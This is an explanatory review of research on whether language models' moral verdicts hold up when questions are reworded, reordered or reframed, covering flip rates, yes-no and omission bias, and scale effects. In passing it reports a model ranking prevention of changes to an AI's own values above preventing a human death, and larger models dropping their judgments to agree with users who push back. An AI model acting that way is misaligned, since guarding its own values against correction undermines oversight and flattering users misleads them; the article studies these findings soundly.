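# Do language models' moral verdicts stay the same when the question is reworded, reordered or reframed?

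## What counts as a stable moral verdict

Many people now ask large language models moral questions, such as whether to report a colleague, whether to help a dying parent end her life, or which of two quarrelling friends was in the wrong. The option or judgment that a model gives as its answer is its verdict. Researchers test whether the verdict stays the same when the facts of the case stay the same and only the presentation changes. The verdict sometimes changes, but researchers disagree about how often this happens and whether it happens less with more capable models.

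*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the case of a badly injured deer that a friend could kill to end its suffering. The table lists nine ways to ask a respondent, human or machine, about this case. For each one, it gives the answer that expresses the same verdict, that the friend should kill the deer. The last two forms follow Lee and colleagues. The other seven change the deer case in the same kinds of ways that researchers have changed other cases.

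| What changes | The question | Answer that keeps the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting form) | My friend and I have found a badly injured deer. Which should I do? A. Have my friend kill it. B. Leave it alone. | A |
| Order of the options | The same, but: A. Leave it alone. B. Have my friend kill it. | B |
| Labels | The same, but: Case 1. Have my friend kill it. Case 2. Leave it alone. | Case 1 |
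| Wording | We came across a deer with terrible injuries. What is the right thing for me to do? A. Ask my friend to end its life. B. Let it be. | A |
| Narrator | A hiker and her friend have found a badly injured deer. Which should the hiker do? A. Have her friend kill it. B. Leave it alone. | A |
| Polarity, positive | Do you approve of having the friend kill the deer? | Yes |
| Polarity, negative | Do you oppose having the friend kill the deer? | No |
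| Default: the friend waits | My friend is waiting for my word. Should I have my friend kill the deer? | Yes |
| Default: the friend is about to act | My friend will kill the deer unless I step in. Should I stop my friend? | No |

### The kinds of reframing

A reframing is any change in the presentation of a case or question that is intended to keep the morally relevant facts the same. The right-hand column of the table varies even though the verdict does not. When the question's polarity changes from "approve" to "oppose", a stable respondent who said yes has to say no. Saying yes to both questions gives opposite verdicts, and researchers call a tendency to do this yes-no bias.

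The two default questions work in a similar way. If both answers are no, the deer goes on suffering in the first version and dies in the second. Lee and colleagues count that pair as omission bias, a preference for not acting over acting when the outcomes are comparable. They count two yeses as action bias. Yes then no is a consistent preference for killing the deer, and no then yes is a consistent preference for sparing it.

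Swapping the options moves killing the deer from first place to second and also from the letter A to the letter B. If a model's verdict then changes, the model may be showing a position effect, which means favouring an option because of its place in the list, or it may be favouring a letter. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* distinguishes these as "position bias" and "selection bias". Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". To separate the effects, Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, varied polarity, labels and order in every combination, which gives eight forms of one question. Huang also asked for the same judgments as ratings, for example from 0 (totally unacceptable) to 10 (totally acceptable), and as free text with no options listed.

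Other studies rewrite the story itself. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) uses 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Some of the edits are trivial, such as a change of weather or one irrelevant extra sentence. Others retell the story in the third person and call the original narrator "the main person". van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed the task around the story, by asking for the explanation before the verdict or by moving the instructions into the system message, the part of the input that normally sets up the model's role. Other edits add a line such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Other people's reactions might be evidence, so these edits may change more than the framing, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that a model could reasonably change its verdict in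 response.

Comparing verdicts tests stability only if the facts of the case stay the same. Huang's approve and oppose questions differ only in the verb, so there is little doubt that they describe the same story. Free rewording needs to be checked because it can change the facts. One question in *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) is whether to bring a dog or a watercolour in from the rain first. The instruction for rewording it required the same animal, object, setting, exposure time and options, and ruled out any new hazard or moral rule. Each candidate then had to pass separate checks that it kept the meaning, kept the constraints, read as natural English and changed the wording in substance. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two reviewers read 100 of their rewritten conflicts. Both judged that all 100 kept the core conflict, and 94% of the texts passed every check, with small faults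 of tone or placement in the rest. It is less clear that the default questions about the deer are morally equivalent, because someone who thinks that ordering a death is worse than allowing one may see a difference between them.

### Why one prompt can produce two verdicts

A model may contradict itself even when it is asked exactly the same question twice. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. Lowering a setting called temperature makes the most probable token more likely to be drawn, and raising it makes that token less likely. For example, a model that answers A or B and picks A 70% of the time at temperature 1 would pick A about 84% of the time at temperature 0.5 and about 60% at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the software always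 takes the most probable token, so the answer should be A every time.

In practice, a model's answers may still vary at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation to the way servers process many users' requests together. The size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which may change the answer when two options are nearly tied. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, found that verdicts occasionally changed between repeats even at temperature 0. Researchers also can't always choose the temperature. Huang ran every call at temperature 1, partly because the providers' interfaces for reasoning models reject other values.

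Models also differ in how developers made them and how users run them. A base model has only learned to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, typically with example conversations and feedback on its answers. Many assistants have a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate thinking before it answers. Madur compared verdicts from the same underlying model with this mode on and off. Not every model allows this comparison. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, thinking is always on in those two models, and its amount varies with the request. When a model reasons first, the software samples every word of the thinking as well as the answer, so two runs can reach their verdicts through different reasoning.

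### Measuring a change of verdict

The most common measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the verdict changes between two presentations of the same case. The flip rate is hard to interpret without a noise floor, the share of cases in which the verdict changes when a researcher repeats the identical prompt.

Suppose a model picks option A 70% of the time and option B 30% of the time under both wordings of a dilemma, so the wording has no effect. A researcher who collects one answer to each wording will still have a 42% chance (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) of getting two different verdicts. Over many dilemmas like this one, the flip rate would be 42%. The noise floor would also be 42%, because two answers to the same wording differ just as often.

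Now suppose that the model picks A 90% of the time under the first wording and 60% under the second, so the wording matters a good deal. The chance that single answers to the two wordings differ is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 42%, so the flip rate is the same as in the first example. The noise floor helps distinguish the two examples, because repeats of the first wording would now disagree only 18% of the time. A more direct measure is the paraphrase spread, the gap between the highest and lowest rate of a given verdict across rewordings of one case. It is zero in the first example and 30 percentage points in the second.

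Measuring the paraphrase spread accurately takes many answers per wording, though. With five wordings, ten answers to each and a true rate of 70% for every wording, chance alone would typically produce a spread of around 30 points.

Noise floors from different studies are not always comparable either. For the 70% model, two runs disagree 42% of the time, but three runs are not unanimous 63% of the time. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report three-run agreement, and they calculate flip rates by comparing each reframed answer with the most common of three baseline verdicts. Comparing the majority verdict under each wording removes most of the noise. With 25 answers to each wording, the 70% model would appear to flip about 3% of the time. But this also makes real effects look smaller. The 90% and 60% model would appear to flip only about 15% of the time, because its majority verdict is usually A under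 both wordings.

A model's decisiveness is how far its repeated answers are from an even split. It affects the flip rate even if the wording has no influence. If a model chooses A in 95% of runs, two runs disagree less than 10% of the time.

In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) surveyed 28 models, using separate measures for indecision and inconsistency. They put each dilemma in six forms (three templates, each with the options in both orders) and estimated the probability of each answer by sampling at temperature 1. For each dilemma, they measured indecision by calculating the entropy of the answers to each form and averaging it across forms. Entropy is highest when the answers split evenly. They measured consistency as one minus the average divergence of each form's probabilities from the mean across all forms.

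Suppose one model picks A half the time under each of the six forms, and a second always picks A under three forms and always picks B under the other three. Both pick A half the time overall. With logarithms to base 2, the first model scores 1 for both entropy and consistency, because its answers vary within each form but the form doesn't change how often it picks A. The second scores 0 for both, because its answer never varies within a form but depends on which form is used.

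### Repeatable, stable and right

Repeatability, stability under reframing and correctness are separate properties of a verdict, and having one can hide the lack of another. A model that always picks the first option would give the same verdict about the deer a hundred times, then the opposite verdict a hundred times if the options were swapped. Yes-no bias can behave like this in real models, and rerunning a prompt will not expose it. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) documented the bias, and Huang notes that it persisted when the same questions were asked again.

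A stable verdict can still be wrong. In one of the easy cases in the survey by Scherrer and colleagues, a driver approaches a pedestrian who is crossing the street and can either slow down or accelerate and hit the pedestrian. A model that chose to accelerate under all six forms of the question would be as stable as one that always chose to slow down. A model could also score well on stability by ignoring the case altogether. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), a study of clinical dilemmas, therefore includes a control that reverses the ethical content of the case. A model that takes the content into account should then change its verdict.

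Stability under one reframing may not carry over to another. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), training reduced how often the model's verdict flipped when the answer options were reversed, from 14.3% to 6.6%. How often the model sided with whoever told the story, whichever party that was, barely changed (45.3% before, 44.0% after).

Changing verdicts do imply error if a case has two options, only one is right, and the reframing leaves the relevant facts unchanged, because two opposite verdicts cannot then both be right. A model that flips on 20% of such cases must be wrong in at least 10% of its answers. We can calculate this minimum without knowing which answers are wrong, which is a large part of the appeal of measuring stability in dilemmas where people disagree about the answer.

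### Who depends on a stable verdict

Someone who asks a model for moral advice usually describes the problem once, in their own words. If the verdict depends on how they describe it, two people with the same problem can get opposite advice because one of them wrote more formally, and neither will know. The advice may still sound convincing; Maier, one of the researchers who documented yes-no bias, told the psychology news site PsyPost that people should not rely on it uncritically. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) applies the same concern to institutions. When an analyst consults a model for an ethics committee or a content-moderation team, the phrasing of the question may determine the recommendation, even though the committee or team never sees it.

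Inferring a model's values from its answers raises a related problem. A model that tends to answer "no" would appear to oppose mercy killing if asked whether it approves of killing the deer, but to support it if asked whether it opposes killing the deer. An evaluator who asked only one of these questions would report a value that the answer to the other would contradict. Framing affects people's answers too, but a single model may give the same skewed answer to a great many users.

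Researchers interpret the evidence in three ways. The first view is that moral verdicts become steadier as models become more capable. One piece of evidence for this is that Lee and colleagues found less omission bias in the larger models of a family than in the smaller ones. Oh and Demberg, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva, support a second view, that verdicts still depend on how the case and the task are presented. Huang's results suggest a third, that the answer format distorts a steadier underlying judgment, or stance. A model's stance is the side it favours, and how strongly, when a researcher averages its answers over balanced forms of the question.

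## The case that more capable models judge more consistently

To give the same verdict on two versions of a question, a model has to recognise that they are the same question. When the options in the deer case swap places, a respondent who favours killing the deer has to choose the other letter. A model that can't follow the question well enough to do this will still answer, but its answer will depend on something other than the case, perhaps the letter that most often came next in similar training text, and a reframing can easily change that. A more capable model responds to what the question means, which a reframing doesn't change, so its verdict should stay the same.

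This argument requires only that larger models read better, which they do, not that they have firmer moral convictions. If it is right, the smallest models should be the least stable, even on questions with obvious answers, and larger models should change their verdicts less often than smaller ones of the same family. Making the task clearer should also make the same model more consistent, and there is some evidence that it does. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, a model changed its verdict on 14.3% of ambiguous dilemmas when the order of the options was reversed, but on only 4.3% after seeing a few arbitrary worked examples in its prompt. Arbitrary examples can't have taught it much about ethics, so they probably helped it understand the task.

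### Small models in the MoralChoice survey

Much of the early evidence comes from the 2023 survey by Scherrer and colleagues. The 28 models it tested are now outdated, but researchers still use its dilemmas and measures. Its dataset, MoralChoice, has 687 clear scenarios, in which most of the human annotators preferred the same action, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. Each model answered every scenario in all six question forms, five times per form for the clear scenarios and ten times for the ambiguous ones.

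For each scenario, Scherrer and colleagues calculated how often a model picked an action under each of the six question forms, then averaged these rates. They call the average the marginal action likelihood. It estimates how likely the model is to pick the action when the question form is chosen at random.

Their consistency measure, which they call question-form consistency, compares the rate under each form with that average. If a model picks an action at rate p under one form and at rate m on average, the divergence for that form is

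p × log₂(p/m) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p)/(1 − m)),

where a term that starts with zero counts as zero. Consistency is one minus the average divergence across forms.

If a question has only two forms, and the model always picks the action under the first and never under the second, the rates are 1.0 and 0.0 and the average is 0.5. The divergence is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 for each form, so consistency is 0. If the rates are instead 0.9 and 0.7, the average is 0.8. The divergences are about 0.053 and 0.041, which average 0.047, so consistency is about 0.95.

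This measure is lenient, since a paraphrase spread of 20 percentage points lowers the second model's score by only 0.05. Scherrer and colleagues set the threshold for consistency at 0.6. A model that picked an action 85% of the time under half of the question forms and 15% of the time under the other half would score 0.61, so it would count as consistent even though its usual verdict depended on the form.

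The two measures help to explain why a model's answers are split. The entropy of the marginal action likelihood is the sum of the average entropy within each question form, which measures indecision, and one minus the consistency, which measures the effect of the form.

On the survey's clear scenarios, most models strongly favoured the commonsense action, but six small ones were much less certain overall. Three were OpenAI models with an estimated 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training, and the usual measure of its size). They were confident under each form of the question, but their answers changed with both the order of the options and the template. The other three, one from Google and two from the BigScience project, had between 80 million and 1.1 billion parameters and were consistent but uncertain. Their consistency means little, because a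 model that chose at random every time would score a perfect 1 for consistency.

These results fit well with the argument about reading. A model that can't tell that running someone over is the worse option, or that chooses it only when it's listed first, has probably not understood the question. By contrast, GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 were consistent and certain, even on the ambiguous scenarios.

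Size doesn't explain all of the survey's results, though. Two other Google models with under a billion parameters were not among the six outliers, and some larger models were confident but inconsistent. The large commercial models had also received more training on human preferences than most of the open ones, and Scherrer and colleagues suspect that this training is why the commercial models had clear preferences.

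### Consistency across 300 topics

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion about models' consistency than most earlier work. They used GPT-4 to write questions on more than 300 topics, some controversial, such as euthanasia, and some not, such as national parks. The set had 3,793 questions, or 8,005 counting translations. They then compared a model's answers across paraphrases of a question, related questions on one topic, four languages, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions.

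The models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as the human participants, or more consistent. In the human comparison, 84 people answered several related questions about one controversial American issue, and another 81 answered paraphrased questions. Moore and colleagues scored inconsistency on a scale where 0 means identical answers and about 0.46 means a complete switch between support and opposition. Across related questions, people averaged 0.29 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model averaged 0.19.

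The comparison with people favours the models somewhat, because Moore and colleagues could read off the probability a model gave each answer but had only one answer per question from each person. A model that leaned 60–40 towards "yes" on every paraphrase would score 0, meaning perfect consistency. A person with the same leaning would look inconsistent, because they would say yes to some paraphrases and no to others.

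The same thing may help to explain why base models were mostly more consistent than the chat models developers had made from them. That result doesn't fit the capability argument, since chat models are better at following instructions. The Llama 3 base model averaged 0.12 across related questions and varied little by topic (0.07 to 0.20), while the chat model ranged from 0 to 0.45. Much like the human participants, the chat model was almost perfectly consistent on women's rights and very inconsistent on euthanasia. If a base model spreads its probability fairly evenly over the answers to every question, its answers can't change much when the question does. A chat model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer may keep that answer when the question changes or switch to the opposite one.

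Moore and colleagues report that most of the models below 34 billion parameters favoured options because of their order, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as an exception. They suggest that earlier researchers may have found more inconsistency because they mostly tested small models. However, they do not claim to have shown that consistency grows with size. They did not test whether their findings held across scales, because smaller models had trouble giving answers in the right format.

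### Preferences that fit a single ranking

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim about scale in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. Few of these choices are moral dilemmas, but if a model has stable values, its choices should be consistent with one another. Mazeika and colleagues tested this in two ways.

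First, they looked for cycles. A model that prefers x to y, y to z and z to x has no consistent ranking of the three. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns of choices are cycles. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

They also tried to summarise each model's choices with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how much the model favours it. Because choices vary between repeats, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The predicted probability that the model picks x over y is then

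Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If x and y have the same average utility, the formula gives 50%. Having fitted the numbers to some of a model's choices, Mazeika and colleagues checked how well they predicted others. The predictions became more accurate as models grew, and larger models were also more decisive.

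By 2026, smaller models also showed this kind of coherence. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the fitting on seven recent models, with outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. For Qwen3.5-9B, which has about 9 billion parameters, the figure was 93.6%, slightly higher than for the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2.

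#### What happened to option order

A model can score high on these tests even if the order of the options strongly affects its answers, because Mazeika and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers. If a model always picked option A, regardless of which outcome was listed there, they recorded a 50–50 preference between the two outcomes.

They defend this in an appendix, arguing that models use "always pick A" to express indifference when they have to choose. GPT-4o picked A in both orders when the choice was between $3,000 and a car. In both orders, it chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Averaging the two orders also made utilities fit the choices better across many models.

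This is good evidence that GPT-4o has a preference that survives reordering when the stakes are lopsided. It is weaker evidence that the model picks A to express indifference, because a constant pull towards the letter A would produce the same pattern. That pull would decide close calls but be outweighed when the model strongly prefers one option. Under either explanation, someone who asks only once gets a verdict determined by the order of the options when the call is close, as it often is in moral dilemmas.

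Mazeika and colleagues add that order effects become rarer as models grow, because larger models are less often indifferent between the options. If so, part of the improvement comes from stronger preferences rather than better reading of the question, since a change in wording or order is less likely to reverse a strong preference.

#### Why few cycles do not show stability under rewording

A model can avoid cycles completely and still change every verdict when the wording changes. Suppose a friend asks for an opinion on a bad novel, and a model has to compare telling the truth, saying nothing and telling a white lie. Under one wording it ranks truth first, then silence, then the lie, and under another it ranks them in the reverse order. Neither ranking contains a cycle, but all three pairwise verdicts have reversed. A model that always preferred the option with the longer description would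 have no cycles either, but its verdict would change whenever someone expanded the shorter description enough to make it the longer one.

Consistency also depends on which outcomes are compared. Almost any model that understands the words will give the same answer every time when choosing between a kayak and an asteroid strike. A low rate of cycles over 500 outcomes this varied is good evidence of comprehension, but weaker evidence of consistent judgment in dilemmas where both sides have a serious claim.

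Mazeika and colleagues tested rewording separately. They translated the questions into six other languages, changed the punctuation and spelling, asked for the preference in different words, replaced the labels A and B, and put the questions after long stretches of unrelated software code. The utilities hardly changed. But the researchers ran these checks only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and they measured the trend in coherence across 23 models with one standard prompt. Their results therefore don't show whether stability under rewording increases with model size.

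That prompt is also unusual in describing the two options as observations about the state of the world and asking which state the model would prefer. A model could take this as asking which news is more welcome, not which outcome it should bring about. Someone might be more pleased to hear that they had won a prize than that a stranger had recovered from an illness, and still give up the prize to save the stranger. So even a coherent ranking of news might not match the model's verdicts about what to do.

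#### Changing the task around the choice

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested the coherence claim more stringently. They asked five models to choose between 50 outcomes of the same kind in five contexts. One context was just the question. In the other four, the prompt made the choice part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. As in the original study, they averaged over both orders.

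The ranking of outcomes stayed broadly the same across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. However, about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and for a typical pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was about 2.5 times as large in one context as in another. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay, but it did so for none of the regions when asked the bare question.

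Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found a similar problem with the amounts models gave when estimating what another person would want. For example, the amount a model estimates someone would pay to exchange one item for another should match the difference between its estimates of what they would pay for each. Ford and colleagues found that no single utility function could reproduce the models' answers.

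Trhlik and colleagues also report that sensitivity to context seems to rise with capability, which would count against the view that more capable models judge more consistently. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rankings differed significantly between contexts in 33% of comparisons, compared with 12% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama. But the average shift was nearly the same for Claude (2.6 places) and the small Llama (2.7), and only 1.5 places for a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Noisier answers make a real shift harder to detect, so Claude may have had more significant shifts partly because its answers were steadier within each context. The utility ratios do support Trhlik and colleagues' interpretation, since they varied least in the small Llama and most in Claude.

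It isn't clear that any of this is the kind of instability that matters here. A model drafting a Reddit post may choose what a Reddit user would say, and Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the context changed the models' preferences or their guesses about what the user expected. Ordinary rewording had much less effect. In a companion experiment on opinions about countries, they found significant differences for the 70-billion-parameter Llama in 37% of comparisons between contexts, but in only 10% of comparisons between paraphrases. So the criticism limits how far one can generalise from a coherent ranking, but it largely doesn't affect the narrower claim about paraphrases.

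### Distance from human choices

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tests the widest range of model sizes, with 75 configurations from 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters. Some of these are the same model with reasoning mode on and off. Takemoto generated 10,000 scenarios based on the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The scenarios varied nine factors, such as the number of people, their ages and whether they were crossing legally.

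Takemoto calculated how much each factor changed a model's choices on average. For example, if a model spared the young in 70% of otherwise comparable cases and the old in 30%, the effect of age would be 0.4. Nine such numbers describe a model's preferences, and another nine describe the human average. The distance between the two sets fell as models grew, roughly in proportion to size to the power −0.10, so a model ten times larger was about 21% closer to the human average. Size accounted for half of the variation in distance (on a logarithmic scale), and distance also tended to fall with size within the DeepSeek, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

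Larger models also varied less around this trend. Some small models were close to human choices, while others of similar size were far from them. Takemoto judged this difference in variation from the plot, without a statistical test, and describes the larger models as more reliable and consistent.

But this is consistency between models. Every model received identical prompts, so the data can't show whether any of them would have changed its choices under a different wording. Two large models could be equally far from the human average even if both would reverse half of their verdicts after a paraphrase. Takemoto also leaves open whether larger models are converging on a shared set of preferences or becoming more internally consistent.

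The results do offer some indirect support for the argument about reading. If a model ignored the scenarios and answered by position, age and most other factors would have close to zero effect on its choices, which would put it some distance from human choices. Some of the improvement with size may come from models starting to respond to the content at all.

### Small and large models of the same family

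Models from different developers differ in much more than size. Comparing a small and a large model from the same family removes some of these differences, though developers may still train the two differently. In *Can We Trust Them?*, Delaflor, Delgado Solorzano and Toxtli (2025) gave 70 ethical vignettes to models of two sizes from several families, then changed the vignettes. The table shows the share of each chat model's choices that changed. It includes sizes in billions of parameters (B) where the models' names don't show which is larger.

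| Small and large model | Small: choices changed | Large: choices changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro | 11.9% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o | 7.1% | 11.4% |
| Mistral Nemo and Large | 29.4% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B and 68B | 31.0% | 13.6% |
| Llama 2 7B and 70B | 32.3% | 52.7% |
| Llama 3 8B and 70B | 36.8% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 15.2% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2 8B and 70B | 16.4% | 7.5% |
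| WizardLM 7B and 33B | 16.7% | 14.8% |

The larger model changed its choices less often in seven of the nine pairs, and the average fell from about 22% to 14%. This is some of the most direct support for the first view. The GPT-4o exception may be chance, since it amounts to eight changed choices against five, but the Llama 2 exception is much too large to be chance.

The figures have two problems. Delaflor and colleagues ran each prompt three times at a temperature of 0.7 but do not report how often the verdict changed between runs of the same prompt. Some of the changes would probably have happened without any edit to the vignette, and the larger models may seem more consistent only because they were more decisive. The second problem is that some edits went beyond rewording. They added a phrase that emphasised a value such as privacy, or mentioned that the decision-maker had consulted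 consumer groups, and either could reasonably change a careful reader's verdict.

Size did not help the base models in the same way, and in two of the three families the larger one changed its answers more often. Every base model also changed its answers more often than its chat version, and five of the six did so at least twice as often. Moore and colleagues found the opposite, possibly because the studies used different methods. Moore and colleagues read the probabilities of the answer letters directly, while Delaflor and colleagues classified short written replies, and base models often wrote nothing usable. The small DeepSeek base model gave a choice for only 19 of the 70 vignettes.

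A further exception comes from Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*. They asked 15 models how far they agreed with statements about sacrificing some people's interests for the greater good, using six versions of the instructions, some with the answer scale reversed. Each model received one score for its attitude to causing harm and one for its attitude to helping strangers impartially. The answers were steady enough to report 25 of the 30 scores. The failures included Yi-34B and Falcon-40B, while the much smaller Yi-6B passed on both scores. However, the researchers chose the cut-off by eye. They also pooled answers to different statements, so a model that firmly accepted some harms and firmly rejected others could have looked unsteady.

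Newer comparisons within model families are mixed, and few of them directly measure the consistency of a model's own moral verdicts. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), results vary less between languages in the larger models of the Qwen3.5 series. But the task was to judge the values expressed in a text, and each question had a correct answer, so the result shows that larger models understand moral language more evenly across languages, but not that their own verdicts are steadier.

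Many recent models already rarely change their verdicts when a question is simply reworded or reordered. Madur found that five model families from 2025 and 2026 gave the same verdict on at least 90% of paraphrase pairs. In *ABHBench* (2026), every model was more consistent on moral choices than on other choices, and most showed no statistically significant order effect in any scenario. The exceptions were OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o3-mini, which showed one in about 9% of scenarios.

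Larger models do worse in some tests where the user pushes back. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026) compares different sizes of models that take both images and text. Size made little difference when the researchers added persuasive arguments or misleading hints in text and images. But when a user denied that the model's judgment was right, the larger Qwen and Gemma models often abandoned it more readily than the smaller ones. The researchers suggest that greater capability may make a model more inclined to agree with the user. If so, the skill that helps a large model recognize a reworded question as the same question may also help it detect what the user wants to hear.

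## The case that verdicts still depend on how the question is put

A model can interpret a question correctly and still give an answer that depends on the wording. For example, it may distinguish "approve" from "oppose" but tend to answer no whether it is asked if it approves of an action or opposes it. If so, better comprehension alone will not make its verdicts stable. People who hold the second view think this often happens in capable, recent models.

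Their argument starts from a point on which rival moral theories agree. A utilitarian judges an action by its consequences and a Kantian by duties, but neither thinks that robbing a shop becomes more acceptable because the question contains the word "not" or the shop has a different name. If a model's verdict reverses after a change like that, something other than the morally relevant facts has decided it. A single answer is therefore poor evidence of what the model values, because it doesn't show whether another wording would have produced the opposite verdict.

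The evidence that wording, order or framing affects verdicts is most convincing when the change is clearly irrelevant, the models are recent, and verdicts reverse more often than they do when the same prompt is run twice. Few studies meet all three conditions.

### Doing nothing and saying no

Cheung and colleagues ran four studies, three of which compared models with people. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1. They were asked either to advise someone facing a dilemma or to answer as a person in that situation would.

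Study 1 used 22 dilemmas and a representative US sample of 285 people. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, nine were collective action problems, which set self-interest against the greater good, such as whether to save water during a drought. The other 13 were moral dilemmas that set costs and benefits against a moral rule, such as whether to allow a medically assisted suicide. The models were more altruistic than people in the collective action problems. In the moral dilemmas they usually favoured doing nothing, and this omission bias was stronger than people's.

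The models favoured inaction whether or not acting would have broken a rule. Concern for rules often favours inaction, because many moral rules forbid things, but it can't fully explain this result. A model biased towards answering "no" could also appear to be biased against acting, because "no" tends to be the answer that means doing nothing.

To separate the two, a researcher has to vary both the question and what happens by default. The example below extends one from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, in which a person's roommate needs help at the time of an important call.

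| Situation | Question | What "no" means |
|---|---|---|
| You are already on the call | Do you leave the call to help? | You stay on the call (inaction) |
| You are already on the call | Do you stay on the call instead of helping? | You go and help (action) |
| You are with your roommate and the call is about to start | Do you leave to join the call? | You keep helping (inaction) |
| You are with your roommate and the call is about to start | Do you stay with your roommate instead of joining the call? | You join the call (action) |

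Someone who thinks the roommate matters more will answer the four questions yes, no, no, yes. Someone who always prefers to carry on as before will answer no, yes, no, yes. Someone who answers no to all four shows only a preference for the word "no".

In Cheung and colleagues' preregistered Study 2, 474 people and the models answered similarly reworded dilemmas. The models again showed omission bias. Most of them also tended to answer "no", so their decision or advice flipped with the wording, while people had no such bias. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4o as the exception among the models.

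Study 3 repeated the comparison with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts, and the models showed both biases again. According to 404 Media, the yes-no bias averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points across the four models, so even the smallest model bias was about twice the human average.

The largest effect 404 Media reports is in dilemmas about helping others, such as whether to quit a job that one hates but that does a lot of good. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it only required carrying on as before.

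So the models would look about as altruistic as people in a test where helping always meant acting, and almost perfectly altruistic in one where helping always meant doing nothing. If the collective action problems in Study 1 worked the same way, some of the models' apparent generosity there may have been a preference for leaving things as they were.

Omission bias, however, is weaker evidence than yes-no bias that verdicts depend on how the question is put. A model that treats causing harm differently from allowing it may be applying a moral principle, but there is no moral theory in which the right action depends on whether choosing it means answering "yes" or "no".

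The four models are also old. Huang tested ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families at various reasoning settings, and found that the form of the answer caused some bias in all 23 configurations.

### Biases that chat training may introduce

To find the source of the biases, Study 4 compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat version, and Centaur, which had further training on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that only the chat version showed strong omission and yes-no biases.

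The base model's result is weak evidence by itself, since a model that always answered close to 50–50 would show neither bias. Centaur is a more informative comparison because it also had further training and did not end up with the biases. This suggests that the biases come from what a chat model learns from its examples and feedback, not from further training in general. However, Centaur was trained on the choices of people, who lack the yes-no bias, so its training was unlikely to produce one. All three are also versions of a single model, and other developers may train their chat models differently.

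Maier told Dolan that the attempt to match what the company and its users considered good behaviour had caused the biases. He concluded that asking people to rate a model's answers is not enough to catch such problems. Someone who rates one answer at a time may find "no, I wouldn't do that" sensible and well argued, and may think the same of a "no" to the reverse question, because they would have to compare the two answers to see the contradiction.

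If this is right, it weakens the argument from capability. A larger model may more reliably recognise that two questions are equivalent, but the post-training that makes it a useful assistant can also teach it a habit of refusing, which better comprehension does not remove. The evidence from one family of models makes this plausible but does not establish it.

### Omission bias in 218 contested cases

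Cheung and colleagues used only 13 pairs of moral dilemmas, too few to show much about how individual models differ or which conflicts produce the most bias. Lee and colleagues pointed this out and built a larger test, starting from the 680 ambiguous scenarios in MoralChoice.

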